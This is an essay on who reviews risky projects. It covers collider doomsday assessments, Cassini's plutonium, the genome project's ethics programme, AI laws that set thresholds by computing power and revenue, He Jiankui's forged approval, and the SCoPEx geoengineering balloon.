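In 1942 physicists on the American atomic bomb project began to worry that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread and burn up the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague wrote the main study at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their report is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, but project physicists had done the basic calculations before the test.

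Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they concluded it was unreasonable to expect such a chain reaction, and that one without limit was even less likely. They admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They gave no figure for the risk.

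In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Compton reportedly said he would have called off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

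Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected the figure. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the study was so conclusive that no meaningful probability could be derived from it. Kent infers that Compton did say something of the kind, because he never corrected Buck's article.

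Bethe was probably right about the physics. Compton's remark is more troubling as evidence of how the decision was made, because it suggests that a senior scientist had privately chosen how much risk to take with all life on Earth. The project's own staff did the review, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from knowing about the question. No outside body could have stopped the test, though President Truman could have.

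### The strangelet worry

Physicists built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, a US Department of Energy laboratory on Long Island, to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The collisions were meant to recreate the hot mix of particles that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. The worry was what might form as that mix cooled.

Protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called up quarks and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays quickly. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter containing many strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it would be called a strangelet, but nobody has ever found one.

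A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel atomic nuclei, which are also positive. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus. This would make the strangelet positive for a while, but it could then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. In the worst case, this would go on until the Earth was a very dense ball about 100 metres across.

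Four physicists reviewed the danger for Brookhaven. In the final version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, set out four conditions for a disaster and explained why each was unlikely:

- Strange matter would have to be stable without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star, but searches had found no sign of any that was.
- Very small strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, but small lumps should be less stable than large ones.
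- The stable form would need a negative charge, but theory strongly favours a positive one.
- The collider would have to produce a strangelet, which is a cold, dense object, in an extremely hot collision. The reviewers repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.

They also estimated how often a collision would make a particular small, negatively charged strangelet, if it could exist. A standard model of how particles clump together gave about one in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making at least one was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

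### A review that followed the approval

The public dispute began by accident in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed letters from readers who feared that RHIC would make a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, replied that this was impossible, but he also raised a second possible disaster, involving strangelets, which he called "not plausible". On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth".

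Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, was already assembling a committee of physicists from outside the laboratory. Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chaired it, and the other members were Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale and Wilczek. The day after the headline, before the committee had reported, Marburger announced that responsible scientists had examined the issue and found "no chance" of disaster.

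*First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), an issue of Brookhaven National Laboratory's staff newsletter, records that on 12 August the Department of Energy formally approved the start of operations. The official who signed the approval cited the fact that the project had met its budget, schedule and ordinary safety requirements. The committee's report is dated 28 September, according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The laboratory announced the report on 6 October in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), which included Jaffe's assurance that there was "no reason to delay RHIC operation".

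The department formally approved the experiments before the committee reported, although Kent understood that the government had authorised them partly because of the report. The report could still have affected whether they went ahead, because the first high-energy collisions did not take place until June 2000, but the department would have had to reverse its approval to stop them.

The committee was also meant partly to protect the laboratory's reputation. Johnson quotes Jaffe's interview with MIT's student newspaper that August, in which Jaffe said that when someone raises "an absurd safety question", a director can ignore it or treat it as a normal scientific problem. He said Marburger thought ignoring it would do the laboratory too much damage. Jaffe saw a drawback to the second choice too, since people would assume that a question must be a real problem if a committee had been set up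 to study it.

### What the Moon can prove

The committee supported its theoretical case with evidence from nature. Cosmic rays are particles that travel at close to the speed of light, and some are heavy nuclei. They have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, with no atmosphere to stop them. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

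Suppose the Moon has undergone 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions like RHIC's, 100,000 times as many as RHIC would produce in ten years. If the risk over those ten years were one in 100,000, the Moon's collisions should have produced about one fatal strangelet by now. The Moon still exists, so the risk is probably not much higher than that.

The result depends on which nuclei can make strangelets and how fast the strangelets move, so the committee worked through several cases. In the first version of the report, the weakest case allowed a risk of about one in 10,000 that RHIC would destroy the Earth, and the committee wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

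Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, told them that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a number. In May 2000 they issued a revised version with a refined calculation, which lowered the limit to about one in 100,000. They removed the word "comfortable" and now declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

A separate group at CERN had calculated a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, from the rate at which stars explode. Kent multiplied such limits by the world's population, then about six billion, to find how many expected deaths each would allow.

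| Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Where it came from | Expected deaths it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Brookhaven committee, first version, weakest case | 600,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Brookhaven committee, revised version, weakest case | 60,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | CERN group, main result | 120 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Brookhaven committee, revised version, strongest case | 0.12 |

Kent then asked whether any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and he thought the answer was clearly no. If he was right, the limit that the CERN group had called "safe and stringent" could not by itself show that the experiment was acceptable.

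These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The Moon's survival is consistent with any risk below the limit, including none, and Kent wrote that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. The limit in the last row of the table is lower than in the first because it applies more favourable assumptions about strangelets to the same evidence, not because the machine is safer.

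The limits are also less strict than they look. If the risk were exactly at the limit, the Moon would still have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival would not be surprising. For 95 per cent confidence, each of the Moon limits would have to be about three times higher, which raises 60,000 deaths to 180,000.

Both groups' arguments had gaps. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, any strangelet produced would fly on at high speed and might break up before it stopped. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left almost still. The CERN group avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into stars and make them explode, but astronomers see fewer explosions than this would cause. Kent pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production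 at RHIC* (2000), however, that a strangelet might survive long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before reaching a star.

Jaffe and colleagues replied that the odd assumptions needed to escape these limits would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and that no limit could survive "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They said they relied in the end on theory, which is reasonable, and Kent agreed that his objections did not affect the theoretical arguments. But their emphasis had changed. The first report, as quoted in Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC*, said that "existing empirical evidence" firmly excluded a disaster, and put that evidence ahead of the theory. The final version credits "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" and mentions the evidence afterwards.

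The CERN group made a plainer mistake when it announced that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. Its own upper limit on the risk allowed an average of one disaster in that time, which would mean about a 63 per cent chance that the Earth was destroyed. The group's leader, Alvaro de Rújula, later called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. He would have had a point if he meant that an upper limit is not the actual risk. But a risk assessment should take account of how many people would die, and multiplying by the population is the usual way to do that.

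Kent wanted much stricter limits. British rules on nuclear waste tolerated about a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that might kill five people. Scaling that up to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a looser limit, the chance of human extinction from an asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion per year. Kent answered that a natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. His standard may be too strict to be useful, because no evidence from the Moon could come close to meeting it, and the judgment would then depend entirely on how far one trusts the theory.

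The evidence since then favours the committee. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that Sandweiss later led a search for strangelets at RHIC that found no candidates. But Johnson reports that by 2016 Brookhaven had run RHIC for longer than the planned ten years, used copper and uranium as well as gold, and upgraded it to make many times more collisions, all without a new assessment. Ten times as many collisions would make each of the limits in the table ten times weaker. In 2026, a Brookhaven safety talk still quoted the 1999 conclusion (Craner, in *Take Five for Safety*).

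Outsiders had little chance of stopping RHIC. Walter Wagner, who had written one of the letters to *Scientific American*, sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. The government claimed immunity from such suits in the first case, and the court dismissed the second on procedural grounds. Neither court examined the risk. The Department of Energy could have halted the collider, but it owned the laboratory and had paid for the machine.

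### Black holes at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, was designed for much higher energies. In 2003, during construction, a group of physicists appointed by CERN found no basis for any conceivable threat. But some theorists had begun to suggest that space might have extra dimensions, which could make gravity strong enough over tiny distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. Wilczek's assurance in 1999 that colliders could not make them relied on older assumptions about gravity.

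Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this. CERN therefore had a second group update the review in 2008. The group calculated that cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions on Earth as about 100,000 LHC programmes would. By Kent's reasoning, that alone would give a limit on the risk no better than the Brookhaven committee's one in 100,000. The Earth's survival is also biased evidence, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Stars are better evidence because there are many of them and they have undergone far more collisions.

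Black holes raised the same difficulty as strangelets. One made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano, a member of CERN's group, analysed this problem in 2008.

They reasoned that a black hole with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray had made it, so the Earth's survival rules out that danger. The danger from a neutral one depends on how fast it would grow. If it grew slowly, it would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to do serious damage. If it grew quickly, cosmic rays should also have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, but astronomers can see many such stars that are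 very old.

This was a better safety case than RHIC's because it holds even if Hawking was wrong that black holes evaporate. It still relies on assumptions about cosmic rays and dense stars, but it would fail only if several separate mistakes coincided.

The review was no more independent, though, because CERN chose the group, mostly from its own theory division. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed the group's conclusions. The report came out in June 2008, less than three months before the first beam circulated.

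The courts did not intervene here either. Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the Department of Energy in Hawaii over its contribution to the LHC. The judge dismissed the case and, as Johnson notes, said that "policy disagreements" belonged in the political process. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the collider in August 2008, and Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint in 2010. Suing CERN directly is even harder because it was created by treaty and so has immunity from the courts of Switzerland and France, where the collider lies, unless it waives that immunity. Only CERN's member governments, which had been funding the LHC for years, could have stopped it.

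### Cassini's plutonium

NASA's Cassini spacecraft, launched towards Saturn in October 1997, posed a more familiar danger. It carried 72 pounds (33 kilograms) of plutonium-238 and used the heat from it to generate electricity. This form of plutonium can cause cancer if people breathe it in, though it can't explode like a bomb.

An accident had already happened in 1964, when an American navigation satellite carrying 2.2 pounds of plutonium failed to reach orbit and burned up. Its designers had intended the plutonium to scatter in such a case, because they thought spreading it around the world was better than contaminating one place. Soil samples later showed traces in both hemispheres. NASA afterwards used hardened containers, and the plutonium in two later accidents sank to the seabed intact.

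NASA put the chance of a launch accident with Cassini at between 1 in 476 and 1 in 1,100, depending on the stage of the flight, but expected the hardened plutonium to survive one. Cassini was also to fly past the Earth in August 1999 at 42,300 miles an hour, within about 500 miles of the surface, to gain speed from the planet's gravity. If it had gone off course, it could have burned up in the atmosphere, and the plutonium would not have survived.

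NASA estimated that the chance of such an accident was less than one in a million, and that it would cause about 5,000 extra deaths from cancer. The expected toll was therefore under 0.005 deaths. Critics mostly disputed the estimate of 5,000 deaths. The physicist Michio Kaku thought 200,000 more realistic, and Ernest Sternglass, a retired professor of radiological physics, suggested 40 million. Using NASA's probability, the expected toll would still be under 0.2 deaths with Kaku's figure, but up to 40 with Sternglass's.

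NASA's probability estimate was less believable. Johnson found that NASA had put the chance of an accident caused by a software error at three in a trillion. A few weeks after Cassini passed safely, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter, which reached Mars about 170 kilometres too low because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. Cassini had more room for error and would probably have survived a mistake of that size, but an agency that could make such a mistake shouldn't have claimed to know that the odds were three in a trillion. The problem is again that a safety argument can be flawed, and the chance that NASA had overlooked something was far greater than the risk it had calculated.

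Cassini's approval process had more stages than those of the other projects. NASA and the Department of Energy, which supplied the plutonium, assessed the risk. A panel from NASA, the Energy and Defense departments and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then reviewed the safety analysis. All of these agencies except the EPA had a part in the mission, as the Air Force, which belongs to the Defense Department, provided the rocket. The White House also had to approve the launch, and did so less than two weeks beforehand. Opponents sued in Hawaii, but the judge ruled that NASA had considered everything the law required and that the court could not "second guess" its expertise.

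### Right answers and independent reviewers

| Project | Who reviewed it | When | Who else could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | The project's own physicists | Before the test, in secret | The president |
| RHIC | Four physicists chosen by the laboratory's director | After construction and formal approval | The Department of Energy, which owned it; Congress, through the budget |
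| LHC | Two groups chosen by CERN | During construction, and again just before the start | CERN's member governments |
| Cassini | NASA and the Department of Energy, then a panel from four agencies | Before launch | The White House |

The conclusions about the atomic test and the two colliders were probably sound. The arguments for them are good, and the critics mostly accepted the physics. Kent objected that the Brookhaven and CERN groups had misdescribed what their numbers meant. Cassini is harder to judge. The mission was probably safe enough, but NASA's odds were too precise to be credible.

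None of the four reviews was fully independent. Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book about catastrophic risks, observed that each member of Brookhaven's committee either planned to take part in RHIC or wanted its results for his own work. CERN, whose group also reviewed RHIC, planned a similar experiment, so it could have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, but a finding of danger would have threatened its own plans too. The critics also had ties. Kent thanks CERN for financial support in the paper that criticises its physicists.

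The more independent reviews did not consistently have better arguments. CERN's own group relied on one of the best safety arguments, while Cassini, which had the most outside checks, had the least believable probability. Independent reviewers aren't necessarily better physicists, but they give other people a reason to believe the answer, and they might say no when the answer is bad.

RHIC is also poor evidence that bigger projects escape review. Brookhaven already had an older, less powerful accelerator that fired gold nuclei at fixed targets. Jaffe and colleagues thought a dangerous strangelet was immeasurably unlikely anywhere, but more likely at the older machine's energies than at RHIC's. They wrote that the question could have come up before the older machine's gold experiments began. It became a public issue only when RHIC, the largest machine, was about to start.

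### Proposals for a better review

Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist and disarmament campaigner, thought the chance of a strangelet disaster was "tiny", but he also thought the physicists had cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. He proposed two competing teams, one to try to assess the danger objectively and the other to play devil's advocate and do its best to show that the experiment was dangerous. This would have been cheap, and the second team would surely have spotted the "comfortable margin of error" before publication.

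The Brookhaven committee's remark about poor physics assumptions suggests the reply that a team free to assume anything can always invent a disaster that no evidence excludes. Someone would still have to decide which of its scenarios deserved an answer. It might also be hard to find good physicists willing to risk their reputations arguing for something their colleagues consider absurd.

Posner proposed a federal board that would review research in certain dangerous fields and could forbid projects that posed too great a risk to human survival. He doubted that RHIC did much for anyone except physicists, so in his view even a slight risk of global catastrophe was a compelling reason to stop paying for it. In The Harvard Crimson, the physicist Gerald Gabrielse replied that cosmic rays have struck the Moon without harm, an argument Posner had anticipated. This argument addresses the size of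 the risk but not who should decide whether to take it, which is the role Posner proposed for the board.

An earlier proposal would have taken such decisions away from the agency. According to Johnson, a task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, recommended in the 1990s that the commission also regulate the Department of Energy's facilities. The task force said this would remove "the inherent conflict of interest arising from self-regulation". The effort stalled, and the department still regulates itself.

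Johnson would rather rely on judges. He wants people to be able to sue before a government experiment begins, and courts to examine the agency's decision without deferring to it. Judges have been reluctant to do this. In 1987 a federal appeals court, in a case about injuries from nuclear tests, said that a court would be "ill-equipped" to evaluate officials' safety judgments. Johnson's idea of examining the reviewers instead of the physics would partly avoid that difficulty. But a judge who did this at RHIC in early 2000 would have found a committee chosen by the laboratory, members who wanted the experiment to go ahead, and a serious misstatement about risk. The judge might well have stopped a safe experiment. Whether that would have been a bad result depends on how long a second review would have taken. American judges also could not have stopped the LHC.

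Kent suggested that people agree on an acceptable limit for the risk, and that experts with no stake in the project study the dangers, well before anyone was ready to run the experiment. Physicists could also have begun with cautious trials to test their understanding before using the collider at full power. There was time for an early review at RHIC. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had studied another possible collider disaster, the collapse of empty space into a different state, in 1983, when RHIC was only a proposal. Witten published his idea about strange matter the following year, fifteen years before Marburger appointed his committee.

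## Where size brings more scrutiny, and small projects escape it

Brookhaven appointed a committee to study the disasters people feared from RHIC only when the collider was nearly ready to run. The Human Genome Project, a $3 billion effort to read all of human DNA, was already funding research into its own social dangers when it officially began in October 1990. The genome project therefore looks like an exception to any pattern of large projects escaping scrutiny.

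### The genome project's ethics budget

The money came from an unplanned remark by James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and was to run the project at NIH. Answering a reporter at a press conference in October 1988, he said he would set aside part of the budget to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications, soon known as ELSI. Eric Juengst, who ran the resulting programme from 1990 to 1994, recalled in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that the members of Congress who funded NIH were as surprised as the scientists. The set-aside began at 3 per cent, and in 1993 Congress required NIH to spend at least 5 per cent.

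The project's size helped to bring this about. Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, pointed out that people had worried about genetic testing for years, but that the scale of the mapping effort revived the debate. A small share of a huge budget is also a lot of money. NIH and its partner, the Department of Energy, had spent about $76 million on the programme by the end of fiscal 1999, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The programme's budget for fiscal 2023 was $23.53 million (ELSIhub, *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, 2024). By contrast, five per cent of a $200,000 grant would be $10,000, which might pay one researcher for a couple of months.

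Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops American employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people. ELSI research also led to better consent forms and to NIH's rules for sharing genomic data. But its share of the credit for the 2008 law is uncertain, because many other people campaigned for the law and Dolan works at a centre that the ELSI programme funds.

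Most of these achievements concern what people do with genetic information, not whether the project should have gone ahead. Juengst explained that Watson's reasons for the programme took the value of genome research for granted, which ruled out asking whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, noticed that the question "should the Human Genome Project proceed at this time?" had received no rating on their list of research priorities. They did not object, because they thought the project was the wrong body to fund an independent answer.

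Hanna's main complaint was that the programme had no authority over policy and no clear way to reach the people who had it. In 1991, for instance, it announced grants for eight institutions to study how doctors should offer a new test for carriers of cystic fibrosis. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, a congressional research office had published its own report, and much of the debate was over.

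In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a plan by the programme's advisers for an anthology on the genetics of behaviour, and their chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said it needed "some limits to its autonomy". After an outside review, the remaining members resigned too.

Andrews later reported that Watson had said, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done." If he meant it, the programme was a decoy. But Andrews had left after a bitter dispute, and people who had worked closely with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the research. One adviser said Watson had also insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist sceptical of the whole project. If Watson had only wanted a decoy, he would probably have chosen a friendlier adviser.

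ELSI did change some genome research. Juengst thought its most successful work was on how geneticists should conduct their studies, which wasn't on its original agenda. Mostly, though, the programme gave the project a lot of attention but little scrutiny, because nobody it paid could have stopped or redirected the work.

### Computing power and revenue as triggers

Some recent AI laws make oversight depend on size, which they measure by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set the line at 10²⁶. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that a 2023 presidential order, which has since lapsed, used the same figure. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per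 chip, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the American one in about 116.

The states also have a second threshold, which places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The full text of California's law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the law firm Wiley summarises New York's in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026.

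| Law | Duties above the computing threshold | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission; test the model and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | None; there is no revenue threshold | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
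| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | As in California; also file an ownership statement every two years | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | As in California; also file an ownership statement every year and hire an independent auditor every year | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

All three state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Connecticut has a narrower law for the same companies. According to Wilson Sonsini, it has protected their whistleblowers from retaliation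 since 1 October 2026.

A large developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The state can penalise it for breaking that framework, so a cautious developer takes on stricter legal duties than a careless one. A developer can change a framework it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

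Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of developers. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave auditors access to everything they reasonably needed, but let the developer restrict note-taking and require them to read the documents on its premises. The public will see a summary and a redacted report.

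Developers do not need a state's permission to train or release a model. New York and Illinois can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must have a framework. The European Commission has more power. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

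Large AI developers have more legal duties than small ones, but most of the American duties are to disclose information, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. It is unknown whether an auditor's report will ever lead a developer to change a model. The laws also don't cover every large project. A federal laboratory could train a bigger model than any company without owing these duties to a state.

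### When smaller models catch up

The main objection to a computing threshold is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in a little over three years by one that takes 10²⁵, and the developer of that later model would have no obligations under the state laws.

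There is already some evidence for this in V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek itself described V3 as comparable to the leading closed models of the time. The published size of the model and its training data imply that the final training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. This estimate leaves out earlier experiments, but V3 would have been below both thresholds even if the true figure were twice as high.

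California's legislators wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may need more legislation. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it must keep them aimed at the most advanced models and at "well-resourced" developers. As the biggest models grow, it might therefore recommend a higher threshold. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon could then fall outside the law without becoming any less dangerous.

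The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 used computing cost as its threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says this version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total, and also some models that had cost as little as $5 million if they matched the abilities of a larger one. Legislators replaced these tests in March 2026 to bring the law closer to California's.

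The revenue threshold has a different weakness. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the paperwork, but a poor guide to which could cause a disaster. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing for a year. It would have to report on the model at release, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit.

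Still, computing power has a big advantage because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. It is also less worrying for small developers to catch up when defenders can prepare for the danger, because the first large developer's tests give some warning. If those tests show that a model finds flaws in banking software, banks may have a year to fix them before a cheaper model can find them. Defenders can't prepare this way for every danger, and a biological weapon is the obvious exception.

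The European law deals with the objection best, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. Officials have to notice the model first, but a small developer can't be sure of avoiding the rules by training efficiently.

### He Jiankui's forged approval

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. China had banned such work. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR babies are real* reported that government investigators found he had started the project in June 2016, raised the money and organised the team on his own, and used a fake ethical review certificate to recruit eight couples. His university fired him, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

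China's clinical trial registry listed a Shenzhen hospital as having approved the experiment. The hospital's owner said that its ethics committee had held no meeting to approve it and that someone had probably forged the signatures, according to Oman Observer's *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims*. BioEdge's *He Jiankui fired, accused of forging ethics review* adds that the committee wasn't registered with the city's health authorities. In *Criticism pours in on gene editing claim* (Wang and Yang, 2018), the epidemiologist Wu Zunyou said that no ethics committee "would give a nod to such research". He was probably right, which would explain why someone might have forged the approval.

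The rules forbade the project entirely, despite its small size. But with eight couples and a small team, Jiankui He could keep most people from finding out, which would have been impossible for a project as large as the genome project. The few outsiders who did know could only advise him. The *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* found that researchers at the university had expressed serious concerns about his plans and, when he went ahead, urged him to get approval from an ethics board.

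China tightened its rules in 2023. According to the Hastings Center, all research institutes, including universities and institutes that work with companies, must now follow the ethical review requirements, and researchers face penalties for using another hospital's approval or inventing one. Penalties alone might not have deterred a man who was already breaking a ban. A forged certificate would be much harder to use if the trial registry had to confirm each approval with the committee that supposedly gave it.

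### The balloon that never flew

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was also small, but almost everything about it was public. Its subject was solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to release a kilogram or two of particles from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how the plume behaved. Shaw and Stock recount in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Harvard set up an external advisory committee in 2019.

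In 2021 the team planned a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden to test its equipment without releasing any particles. The Swedish Space Corporation called it off after Indigenous Sámi representatives and environmental groups objected. The team told the committee in late 2023 that it intended to suspend the project, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024. The idea was then ten years old, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard geoengineering project abandoned*.

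The committee had not rejected the experiment, and its final report, issued the same day, recommended how the work could proceed if anyone revived it. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributed the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The opponents agreed, and Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) claimed the result as a victory after years of international pressure.

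This was far more scrutiny than a couple of kilograms of dust could justify. But the opponents were mainly worried that small experiments would lead to attempts to alter the whole planet's climate, a kind of long-range effect that an American IRB should leave out of its assessment. Someone who thinks the experiment would have made large-scale geoengineering more likely can reasonably say that the scrutiny matched the risk.

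A much less careful project did fly in 2022, when an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. The government responded the following January by announcing a ban. The start-up had no advisory committee and had not told local people in advance, so nobody had a chance to object.

A member of Harvard's committee warned in *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (Legal Planet, 2024) that the experiences in Sweden and in Alameda, California, could make researchers less open, and wrote that one researcher had already said so. Alameda's city council had just refused to let scientists continue spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in a study of how to brighten clouds. Members of the committee argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*,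 published in *Science*, that standard rules set in advance could reduce such tensions. Scientific American reported that the US National Academies had also recommended clear rules in 2021, along with a national research programme.

The United States had not adopted such a system by the end of 2025, and the rules in 2026 depend heavily on the place. Federal law requires people who try to modify the weather to report it, but not to get approval. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025, and a small research release would be as illegal there as a large one. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a research funding programme worth about £57 million that includes small outdoor experiments. Before those experiments, the researchers must publish an assessment of the environmental effects and consult local people.

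In a 2010 decision, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small scientific studies in a controlled setting. This exception also depends on size, but the decision isn't binding, and people could disagree about whether the open stratosphere is a controlled setting.

### What scrutiny follows

Visibility explains the scrutiny of these projects better than size does. The genome project was enormous and Harvard's balloon project was tiny, but both attracted years of public argument. Harvard had announced its plans, whereas He Jiankui concealed his, and his small project attracted almost no argument until the twins were born.

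Even so, publicity helped stop the balloon but did not stop the genome project. Keutsch needed a launch site, and the Swedish Space Corporation could refuse him one. The scholars who studied the genome project's effects controlled nothing that the project needed. Congress could have cut the project's budget, but it chose to fund both the project and its critics.

The source of the money mattered less than American policy on biology would suggest. Private funding helped the horsepox team avoid a federal review, and He Jiankui also raised his own money. But Harvard's balloon project wasn't protected from scrutiny by relying largely on private donors and the university's own funds. Legal status is no better as a guide, since He carried out an illegal experiment and Harvard's never went ahead despite being legal. The law mattered a great deal once the authorities knew what He had done, but by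 then the children had been born.

A few well-known cases show that a small project can get far more scrutiny than a large one, but they do not show how often this happens.

A regulator that doesn't want to depend on publicity can ignore size. NIH's draft biosafety policy would apply "regardless of NIH funding level", so a $20,000 experiment with a dangerous bacterium would need the same kind of review as a $20 million one. A biosafety committee can ignore size because it knows before the work begins which microbe the researcher has and roughly how dangerous it is. AI regulators have no equally good way to predict what an untrained model will do, which is the best reason for them to start with computing power.

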